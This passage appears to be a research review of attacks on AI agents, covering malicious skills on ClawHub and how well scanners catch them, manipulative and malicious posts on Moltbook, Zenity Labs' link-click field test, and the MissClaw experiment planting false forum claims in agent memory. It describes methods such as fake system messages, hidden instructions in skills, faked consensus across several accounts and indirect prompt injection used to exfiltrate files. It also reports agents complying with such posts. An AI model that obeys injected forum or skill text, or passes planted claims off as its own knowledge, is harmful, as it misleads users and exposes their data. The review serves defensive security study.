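share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of skills that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The scanner has the same d and f in both columns. In the first, which uses the census's share, benign skills outnumber malicious ones so heavily that the 5% of benign skills it flags far outnumber the 90% of malicious skills it catches. If a registry let the scanner block skills automatically at that share, about 97 of every 100 blocked skills would be benign. In early February, a registry could reasonably have allowed automatic blocking.

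In the census, Liu and colleagues tested a rule-based scanner from Cisco and found that at most 1.1% of its alarms were real. This ceiling assumes that the scanner caught all 157 malicious skills, which it almost certainly did not. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rule-based version of Cisco's scanner caught 7.2% of those same skills. At that detection rate, the share of real alarms in the census would have been closer to 0.1%.

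The census's own first step did a little better, since 157 of its 4,287 candidates (3.7%) proved malicious. That rate is still low, but the step was useful because two people could not have read all 98,380 skills, and the pattern search and the sandbox left them with 762. Even a scanner with many false alarms can help narrow down what a human or a slower test should check next, as long as nobody treats its alarms as proof.

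### Detection and false-alarm rates in MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest comparison of scanners. It tested nine tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

The researchers found 703 of the malicious skills in the wild. They started with public reports of attacks, looked for other skills by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from old versions of repositories. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and 86.3% of the skills relied on a false prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Only 12 tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Because the search began with known attacks, the sample may underrepresent subtler skills that nobody has reported.

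To cover other kinds of attack, Guo and colleagues had a language model write more malicious skills and tested each one with a real coding agent in a sandbox. They kept the 3,214 that showed the intended behaviour. Skills with malicious code passed this test 94.5% of the time, and those with only written instructions passed 75.8% of the time. The second figure overstates how often the attacks worked, because a skill also passed if the agent noticed the planted instruction and refused it. The last 27 malicious skills came from the scanners' test files. The benign skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

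The last column of the table applies the formula above to each scanner's results, at the census's share of 0.16%.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Real alarms at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% | 0.2% |
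| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% | 0.2% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 28.7% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% | 0.1% |

The three scanners at the top use language models to judge what a skill is for. They catch most attacks but also flag many benign skills that install programs or ask for passwords, because the same action can be normal in one skill and an attack in another. Popular skills tend to do more than obscure ones, so the false-alarm rates might be lower across a whole registry. VirusTotal's rate of 0.1% is probably too low, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

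VirusTotal's detection rate is 21.6% on the full benchmark but 87.9% on the 703 skills from the wild. Most of those 703 lead to malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the ones that did, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials in other ways. Guo and colleagues conclude that tests on wild skills alone are misleading, because a scanner can do well by recognising one campaign. They are right about how well a scanner would handle new attacks, but 87.9% was probably the more relevant figure for someone installing skills from ClawHub in early 2026. The full benchmark spreads its generated skills over 108 combinations of attack and hiding place, and nobody knows whether future attackers will do the same.

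Most scanners detect written manipulation less reliably than malicious code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in written instructions. It found only 35.8% of the skills meant to slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, and Cisco's scanner found 32.1% of them even with a language model. Unit 42 found a very similar skill on ClawHub, which recommended financial products through referral links. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of written attacks in Guo and colleagues' breakdown, although they write that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks. The main weakness of Sentry's scanner is that it flags nearly a quarter of benign skills.

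The researchers also tried 11 tools made to detect malicious software packages or prompt injection rather than malicious skills, and none was usable. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged all 4,000 benign skills. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only six of them but caught just 12.9% of the malicious ones. Many injection detectors look for instructions in places where there should be only information, so they are a poor fit for skills, which are meant to contain instructions.

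### Disagreement between scanners

Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues compared three tools on the 67,453 skill versions in their May snapshot of ClawHub. VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged 7.7% of them, and a rule-based check of the code and text flagged 6.6%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to look for risky instructions and abilities, flagged 48.7%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one tool, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three tools agreed on 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. If each tool had flagged the same number of skills at random, all three would have agreed on about 170, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

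Results differ mainly because the tools look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of those it labelled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. The review sees the tools' results before it decides, so these shares are not independent evidence of accuracy. VirusTotal also flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub considered clean, far above its 0.1% false-alarm rate in MalSkillBench. If 4.4% were its true false-alarm rate, the share of its flags that are correct would fall from the 26% in the table above to below 1%.

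Koc and colleagues had no human judgements to compare the tools with. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people with security experience assess 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based check 22%. The reviewers were also concerned about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

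These rates measure something different from those in MalSkillBench, some of which look better. A skill could need a closer look because of a careless privacy problem, without being malicious. The 180 skills also may not be typical of ClawHub, because they were drawn from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

### Newer detectors

Etteib and colleagues designed a detector to reduce the computation needed to scan whole registries with a language model. A small model reads each skill, and the detector measures that model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text. A larger model then judges only the passages with the most attention. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the ten highest-ranked passages included the planted instruction 95% of the time. This design avoids Attention Tracker's problem because attention only determines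 which passages the larger model reads.

In the scan of 134,000 skills, people reviewed 359 that had been flagged and found that 131 were malicious and another 80 were offensive tools. The paper reports a precision of 83%, which does not follow from these counts. Malicious skills made up 36% of those reviewed, or 59% with the offensive tools included. Even 36% is far higher than the precision a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would have. If the 359 were all of the detector's alarms, it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of benign skills. A useful detector needs a false-alarm rate that low when malicious skills are this rare. The number of attacks it missed in the wild is unknown, but 82 of the 131 malicious skills had posed as harmless, and most of those got past both SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner.

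SkillLite, which Ou and colleagues released in September, uses a small model that a company can run on its own computers. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages, and the model then judges whether the skill's stated purpose explains them. SkillLite caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 5.1% of the benign ones, rates close to those of the hypothetical scanner above.

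Ou and colleagues also tested SkillLite on the census's 157 malicious skills and 299 benign ones. It caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the benign ones, so 89% of its alarms were correct. But about a third of the skills in that test were malicious. If only 0.16% were, 2.4% of its alarms would be correct. AI-Infra-Guard caught more of the malicious skills (87.3%) but also flagged more of the benign ones (16.7%). Results on this set also depend heavily on the 85 near-identical skills from one actor, since a scanner that doesn't recognise their template can catch at most 46% of the malicious skills.

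VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. These are not a random sample of a registry, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common malicious skills are.

### Malice and excess permission

Even a scanner that correctly sorted every skill as malicious or benign would leave some dangerous ones in the registry. A skill acts with the agent's permissions, so an honest author can do harm by accident or leave an opening for somebody else. For example, if a benign skill reads web pages, has access to private files and can send messages, an indirect prompt injection on one of those pages could make the agent send the files out. Pandey and colleagues found this combination of capabilities in 628 of their 6,309 skills, though they observed no leaks.

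The researchers had a model rate each skill separately for signs of malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how serious the consequences could be given what the skill can reach. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of malice. Probably few of these were malicious skills that the model missed. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills from the benign group in full and found no missed threat, which suggests that at most about 2.1% of that group, or some 125 skills, was malicious.

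Users can learn little about this exposure before they install a skill. Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but in at least one major agent the list only turns off the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Of 6,061 skills, 770 had such a list, and 59% of the lists left out something the skill could do. A skill can also become dangerous even if its author never changes it. Of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside software, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one component, so a change to that component could change what the skill does.

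However, exposure is a poor reason to remove a skill. About half of the sample carried some risk by Pandey and colleagues' definition. Xiong and Zhang, using simple text rules, found signs of at least one sensitive ability in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. No registry can block that many, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on most skills.

The ratings also describe what could happen, which may differ greatly from what does. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample appeared able to run commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. However, a short test covers little of what a skill can do. Individual labels are also somewhat unstable: when the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict on intent.

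Koc and colleagues describe two skills that show why intent and exposure should be assessed separately. One copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub rightly labelled it clean because it works as described. The other controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub labelled it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which was not properly disclosed. Its author needs to fix it, but it should not be classed with skills that steal passwords.

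A registry needs evidence of malice before deleting a skill and banning its publisher. Someone deciding whether to install the skill on an agent with access to company email also needs to know about exposure. Giving the agent less access reduces that exposure, even if the scanner was wrong about the author's intent.

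## Malicious posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents

A malicious post on Moltbook can affect an agent without anyone installing it, unlike a malicious skill, because agents visit the site on their own and read what they find, usually before any person has seen it. Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts, but only AI agents are supposed to write there, while humans watch. The site grew quickly, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

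### How agents read the site

An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill. The skill instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a periodic check-in (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026, *Form Without Function*). At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post. Agents first checked in about every four hours, but Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February.

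Each agent sees only a small part of the site. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the checklist had agents fetch the 15 newest posts in their feed and the ten most popular posts on the site. Zenity Labs gives one estimate that cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts off the list of newest posts within a minute, and another that this took five to ten minutes. An agent that checks every 30 minutes would therefore have roughly a 3% to 33% chance of seeing any particular new post. The popular list hardly changed. Some posts stayed at the top for more than 17 days, and agents reread them at successive check-ins.

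### Instruction files that steer every agent

The checklist has far more influence than any post. Agents download a new copy each time and follow it because their owners once agreed to install the skill. Within half an hour, whoever controls the file can change the behavior of tens of thousands of agents without breaking into any of them. The fake Paperclip skills had the same weakness, since their publisher could also change the instructions after users had accepted them.

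Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 41 archived copies of Moltbook's three instruction files from 30 January to 5 March. They found six changes and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
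| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles for new posts, looser rules on following others | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts per day fell by 48% |

The researchers conclude that agents respond to hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice, though some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The 88% drop may only mean that Moltbook's server refused further actions, which would have happened whatever the agents had read. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Total posting in that community must also have fallen by about 80%, so the ban explains little of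 the initial drop in cryptocurrency posts.

The redesigned checklist is better evidence of steering. It included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. But the data cover only four days after the change, and the new checklist differed from the old one in several other ways. It also made upvoting an explicit step, which earlier files had only recommended, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

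Moltbook's operators made all six changes, and no published case seems to involve an attacker rewriting the files. But in the site's first days, its security was so poor that outsiders could rewrite almost everything else agents read there.

### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found, while browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors, that anyone could query its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys to outside services such as OpenAI's.

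For data poisoning, write access was the more serious problem. Anyone on the internet could edit any post, including the popular ones that agents reread at every check-in, so an attacker would not have needed votes or lucky timing to reach a large audience. Wiz demonstrated the editing on one post and does not report any access to the instruction files.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and the last hole was closed by 01:00. The first repairs stopped strangers from reading the sensitive tables but left the posts editable for another hour or so. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently, so other people may have found it too. Nobody has shown that an attacker used it, but Wiz points out that it casts doubt on every post, vote and score from the site's first days, which most studies of Moltbook include.

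The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register as many agents as they liked with a simple program, and the site could not tell an agent from a person using a script. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz describing Moltbook as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that there were no bot farms. They found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to Moltbook profiles, nearly all of them to exactly one agent. Their count is compatible with Wiz's, since Wiz counted every registration, while they counted only agents with a public profile and a linked owner. But these links don't rule out bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description, and the median account had no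 followers, so many could easily be throwaway accounts.

In early February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to admit agents and keep humans out. The test does not stop people from posting through a program, so a Moltbook account is still poor evidence that an agent wrote its posts.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and a spokesperson promised "secure agentic experiences". The site still exists, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human owner.

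Activity had peaked well before the sale. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 33,790 agents posting or commenting on 11 February, the busiest day, and the number fell steadily after that. By 9 March, 96.5% of the agents had posted nothing for more than two days. The main counts of malicious content also come from these first six weeks, an unusually chaotic period, and there seems to be no comparable count from after Meta took over.

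### Malicious posts in the 10a Labs study

In *When Agents Talk*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. A language model separated harmful posts from benign ones, then sorted the harmful ones into three classes. If a post fitted more than one class, the model chose the most severe.

| Class | What it includes | Posts | Share |
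|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | Flattery, fear, false authority, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, unclassified | No second label | 513 | 0.22% |

The study's headline figure of 18.28% harmful posts combines the last four rows, and about 70% of those posts are in the manipulative class. This class is also the least reliable, since experts who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often on it. 10a Labs warns that the label may be too broad. It includes anti-human rhetoric, and many agents on Moltbook wrote manifestos about their own liberation that may have been little more than role play. Excluding this class, 5.4% of the posts were harmful.

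The count of 3,378 malicious posts is more reliable, because a security specialist reviewed posts that the model had flagged as malicious. But many of these posts were not attacks on agents. The two largest groups were a trading-signal scam and a series of false predictions that civilisation would collapse. Two accounts published each group, and together the groups made up 11.5% of the malicious posts. The number of posts written to make an agent do something harmful must therefore be lower, but 10a Labs does not report it separately.

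Some malicious posts imitated system messages to make agents upvote a post or follow an account. Others tried to get an agent to install an untrusted skill or edit its own configuration, changes that would keep affecting it after the session ended. Some asked for access keys or gave the agent commands to run on its owner's computer. Others advertised free access to AI models, but using it would have sent the agent's traffic through a stranger's server, where the operator could read every prompt and alter every answer. Many harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about trading and agent tools, so an agent could not avoid them by staying in respectable communities.

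Two accounts, probably run by one person, published 7,179 spam posts in two floods on 31 January, about 3% of the whole sample. The larger flood repeated a slogan 5,295 times, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The smaller one, with 1,884 posts, contained fake system instructions meant to collect votes and followers. Both came before Moltbook had introduced its test for new posts or closed its database. If the model classed all of the flood posts as harmful, as 10a Labs' description suggests, one person was probably responsible for about a sixth of the harmful posts in the study.

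10a Labs states that it measured exposure and did not try to measure whether any agent was compromised. But it could not see which posts agents had read, so it actually measured how many malicious posts existed. If those posts were spread evenly through the feed, an agent that read the 15 newest posts would see at least one malicious post in about 20% of its checks. After ten checks of 15 new posts each, the chance of having seen at least one would be 89%. These figures are rough because posts actually arrived in bursts, but an agent that used Moltbook regularly in February very probably read some malicious posts. The study has no evidence about what agents did after reading them.

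### Why other studies report different shares

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of posts and comments for patterns typical of attacks. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) looked for posts containing words that might prompt an agent to act. Zerhoudi and colleagues used classes much like those of 10a Labs but assigned posts and comments to them by similarity to human-labelled examples.

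| Study | Material | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Harmful posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | The same posts | Malicious posts | 1.48% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Toxic, manipulative or malicious items | 27.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | The same items | Malicious items | 7.2% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Matches for attack patterns | 3.3% |
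| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Posts with action-inducing words | 18.4% |

The similarity between 18.28% and 18.4% is a coincidence. Manik and Wang counted any post that contained a word such as "use", "run" or "should", so harmless posts such as recipes would count. Their figure shows that agents often give each other advice, but it is very little evidence of how much of that advice is dangerous.

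The gap between 1.48% and 7.2% is harder to explain. Most of the material that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified was comments, which 10a Labs left out, and comments may be malicious more often than posts. Their method also labelled 48.5% of items about economics as malicious. Much of the economic content on Moltbook was automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, so the method may have labelled a lot of spam as malicious. The 10a Labs figure is probably more accurate for posts, because a specialist reviewed posts that the model had flagged.

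Zerhoudi and colleagues traced 20.5% of the harmful material to ten of the 30,528 accounts in this part of the study. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Reddit users downvote bad posts, which hides them from others, but agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvoted. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

### Persuasion and plain injection

Zenity Labs and Zhang, Mei and colleagues both argue that persuasion is a greater danger on Moltbook than crude prompt injection. In *Agents in the Wild*, social engineering (attempts to win agents over by argument or emotional appeal) made up 31.9% of detected attacks, and prompt injection 3.7%. Another 61.5% were what the paper calls API injection. *Agents in the Wild* concludes in its abstract that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

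But these percentages show only how often each kind of attack appeared. The study did not observe whether any of them worked. The frequencies also depend heavily on the search patterns. The 3.7% is about 590 items, yet a separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including typical injection phrases. One of the paper's examples of prompt injection is a post about a programming flaw in Moltbook's voting system, which is a different kind of attack.

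The paper also argues that attack posts were more popular, with an average score six times that of normal posts (309.3 against 51.3). Four posts account for most of this difference. Each scored between about 586,000 and 731,000, although the study observed only 27,269 agents. The detector flagged 15,915 items, so even if all of them were posts, these four received at least 56% of the points given to attack posts. Without them, the average would be no higher than about 135, or 2.6 times that of a normal post. Someone probably inflated the four scores, given that accounts were easy to create and the voting system worked badly. High scores would still have mattered, because they put posts in the popular list that agents reread, but they are weak evidence that the posts persuaded anyone.

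Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 4.9% of the replies to attack posts were compliant, 7.5% were defensive and 17.0% treated the post as a philosophical topic. They regard the philosophical replies as a sign of vulnerability because the agents failed to recognise a threat. That seems too harsh, since an agent that debates a manifesto about machine freedom has not necessarily changed its behaviour. Replies can also miss compliance, because an agent may carry out a hidden instruction without replying. Just over half of all comments in the dataset were exact copies of other comments, so the percentages may reflect the habits of a few automated accounts.

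### Agents that warn each other

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that attracted attention with one post and put instructions for transferring cryptocurrency in others. Several agents explained the attack in the comments and warned others not to process the posts. Zenity Labs could not determine whether any agent had transferred money.

Manik and Wang looked for the same behaviour in 5,712 comments. Posts with action-inducing words drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, which they interpret as an early form of social regulation among agents. But they counted any comment containing words such as "unsafe" or "risky" as a warning, and agents agreeing with a post's security advice would use such words too. They also assumed that agents had written everything in the dataset. Wiz's findings contradict this, so people may have written some of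 the warnings. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied a much larger dataset and found no evidence that agents enforced norms.

Such warnings would have limited value to agents even if they were common. By the time an agent reaches the comments below a post, the malicious text is already in its context, and an agent that only fetches a list of posts may never see the comments. The warnings are more useful to the site's operators, who could examine posts that attract several of them.

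### Zenity Labs' field test

The studies above all rely on text that agents left on the site, but Zenity Labs tested whether posts could make agents do something elsewhere. It published posts linking to its own harmless web page, which recorded each visitor's IP address. In less than a week, the page received just over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 unique IP addresses in over 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72.

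This is the best evidence from the live site that a stranger's post can cause agents to act. The agents belonged to many owners, who chose their own models and settings, and a laboratory cannot easily reproduce that variety.

The number of agents is less certain. Several agents in one company or data centre may share an address, while an agent on a laptop may use several in a week. The posts were also public, so people, search engines and researchers' collection programs could have followed the link. Zenity Labs says it recorded only requests from agents, but does not explain how it recognised them. Its write-up refers to more than 1,000 agents in one place and "hundreds" in another. Several hundred seems a safe estimate.

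The test also gives no attack success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. For scale, 1,000 is about 3% of the agents active on Moltbook's busiest day, but most of the others probably never saw the posts, so the rate among agents that did could be much higher.

Opening a web page is normal and usually harmless for an agent, and an agent that follows a link out of apparent interest may still refuse to send money or reveal a password. Zenity Labs writes that the same mechanism could have delivered far more harmful instructions. It could have, since each visit brought a whole page of a stranger's text into an agent's context, but the test did not show that agents would have obeyed. The word "botnet" in the title therefore overstates the result, because a botnet is a group of hijacked computers that carry out whatever their controller orders, and these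 agents made a request or two each.

Zenity Labs' laboratory results give some reason to doubt that agents would have done whatever a post told them to do. Before the main campaign, the team showed trial posts to its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The agents mostly ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. The write-up gives no rates, and agents on Moltbook may have run on weaker models. An early post on the live site that resembled an injection brought in a few visits. The tested models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's agents would respond to either crude or better-crafted posts.

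### Testing on other people's agents

The people whose agents visited Zenity Labs' page had not agreed to the experiment, and most of them probably never learned of it. In the test's defence, the requested action was about as mild as possible, and nearly every website records its visitors' addresses. Companies and owners also needed to know whether the danger was real. Asking for consent would have changed the result, since owners who knew about the test might have adjusted their agents or watched them more closely.

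The handling of the IP addresses is harder to defend. Many always-on agents run on home computers, so their addresses can identify a household's internet connection, and in the European Union they can count as personal data. Zenity Labs put the addresses' approximate locations on a public map, although a table of visits by country would have supported the same findings. The team also used several accounts on Moltbook, which asks for one agent per person. Other accounts republished versions of the team's posts, so the team lost control of part of the experiment. The write-up mentions no outside ethical review and no attempt to inform the agents' owners.

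Wiz faced a smaller version of this problem when it replaced the text of a live post with a notice about its test, to prove that strangers could edit posts. Moltbook then fixed the flaw, so Wiz could not restore the original, and the site's team deleted the post. Wiz does not say whose post it was. It did report the flaw within minutes and later deleted the data it had accessed.

Studies that only collect public posts are less intrusive, but they also affect people. Manik and Wang considered the privacy risk minimal because agents had written the material. Yet agents on Moltbook often revealed things about their owners, and Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like access keys, posted by 101 agents. 10a Labs said it would destroy any sensitive data it had collected by accident. Zerhoudi and colleagues used scripts to send some types of leaked key to the services that had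 issued them, to check whether the keys still worked. This used strangers' credentials without permission, if only for a moment, and warning the owners would have been more useful than knowing how many keys were valid.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues avoided most of these problems by building a replica of Moltbook and letting only their own agents read it.

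## An experiment on forum misinformation entering an agent's memory

The studies of Moltbook counted posts that agents might have read, but could not follow a post into an agent's memory and measure its effect there. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, published in March 2026. They posted false claims on MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, let their own OpenClaw agents browse it in the background, and then asked the agents for advice on the same subjects. Other accounts agreed with the claims, and the posts contained no hidden instructions.

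### Background reading in the user's own conversation

The weakness comes from running the heartbeat in the user's own session, where strangers' posts can still be in the context when the user next asks a question. An ordinary web search carries less of this risk. If a user asks which version of a program to install and the agent searches the web, the reply will often include a link to a page that the user can open and decide not to trust. In background reading, the agent sees the posts before the user asks anything. By the time the user does ask, the agent may have only a note that no longer mentions the forum, so the claim can look like the agent's own knowledge.

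Developers have a reason to keep the shared session. A heartbeat is supposed to alert the user to anything important, and the agent can better judge what is important if it knows what the user has been working on. The shared session also lets the user reply to an alert without explaining what it was about.

Email, workplace chat, news feeds, code repositories and calendar invitations can all bring in false claims in the same way. Zhang and colleagues chose a social network because one post there can easily reach many agents, and few users see what their agents read. But in their own rough ratings, the possible harm from social networks was medium, while the possible harm from email and workplace chat was critical.

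### The agents and the nine scenarios

MissClaw uses Moltbook's open-source code, so agents read, vote and comment through the same interface as on the real site. The researchers gave every run a new community and reset the site between runs, so no agent could pick up claims from earlier runs.

The experiment used five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with the same tools. They differed only in their persona file, which described the agent as bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical. The nine scenarios covered three fields, with three scenarios in each. Every scenario paired a false claim with a question the user would ask later.

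| Field | False claim on the forum | User's later question | Could the agent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | A version with a known security hole is ready for use | Which version should the team install? | Yes, in public security advisories |
| Finance | The riskier of two cryptocurrency services is the better one | Which of the two should the team use? | No, both services are fictional |
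| Academic references | An invented paper is essential reading | What are the key papers on this subject? | Yes, the paper is in no published proceedings |

An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the faulty version without mentioning the risk, chose the riskier service or cited the invented paper. Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and a model may overlook errors that it would make itself. But these outcomes are easy to recognise and the researchers checked a sample by hand, so wrong verdicts probably explain little of the results.

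### Apparent agreement and the author's status

In the first study, the agent read one thread during a heartbeat and then got the user's question in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member of the community wrote the thread, and whether all the commenters backed the claim or at least one doubted it.

The claims misled agents most often when a moderator made them and everyone agreed. Much of the effect remained when an ordinary user made the claim and everyone agreed, but it fell sharply without the agreement, even when the author was a moderator. This helps attackers, because becoming a moderator of an established community takes time, while someone with several accounts can use them to fake agreement.

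However, the experiment doesn't fully separate consensus from status. In the published examples with full agreement, two of the four commenters are moderators, so some of the effect the paper attributes to consensus may come from status. The threads without agreement also contained a doubting comment, which gives the agent a reason to hesitate. The result may therefore mean that one dissenter protects an agent, rather than that a crowd persuades it. If so, an honest community member could help protect agents by posting a single sceptical reply.

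Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, separated the signals more cleanly. They had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, see the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. When the peers were split, the models gave up a correct answer in 15.6% of cases. Giving one of the peers a title such as team leader raised this to 20.6%. When all six agreed on the same wrong answer, it rose to 62.9%, even with no titles. This last rate ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 2 to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5, so the rate for Haiku 4.5 is a poor guide to how easily false agreement would sway another model.

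Other experiments give less clear results. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with reports that all relied on one unsupported source. The model wrongly treated the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases when the reports came from several publishers and in 75.0% when the same number of reports came from one. Extra publishers alone therefore made no clear difference, but the rate with one publisher was already so high that it left little room for an increase.

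*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), by contrast, found that models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to answers from other language models. This is compatible with the MissClaw result, since a forum moderator is not necessarily an expert, but it suggests that authority can matter more than it did there.

Coordinated accounts already influence what AI assistants tell people. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a commercial network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The accounts publish articles promoting ordinary goods and services, and all nine assistants in the study cited these articles. The articles made up between 4.5% and 20% of the pages cited, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to the network. They are advertising and may be accurate, so the study is evidence that such networks reach assistants, but not that they spread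 falsehoods.

### The sceptical persona and access to search

The table shows how often the claims misled each persona when a moderator posted them and every commenter agreed. In half of the runs, the agent could search the web when it answered the user.

| Persona | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Cheerful | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Curious | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wise | 50.0% | 47.2% |
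| Sceptical | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| All five | 47.2% | 44.4% |

The paper's abstract says agents were misled in "up to 61%" of runs, which is the rate for the bold persona. The average across personas was 47.2%. The percentages fit 36 runs per persona, with bad advice in 22 of the bold agent's runs and 6 of the sceptical agent's. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 45% to 75% for the bold agent and 8% to 32% for the sceptical one. The sceptical agent was clearly harder to mislead, but the differences among the other four could easily be due to chance.

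The sceptical persona's file instructs the agent to ask for sources and states that a popular belief is not necessarily true, which is close to a direct warning against the trick in the experiment. The persona's low rate may therefore reflect this warning more than a cautious personality, and an owner could add such a warning to any agent. The sceptical agent might also reject good advice from a forum, but none of the nine scenarios tested this.

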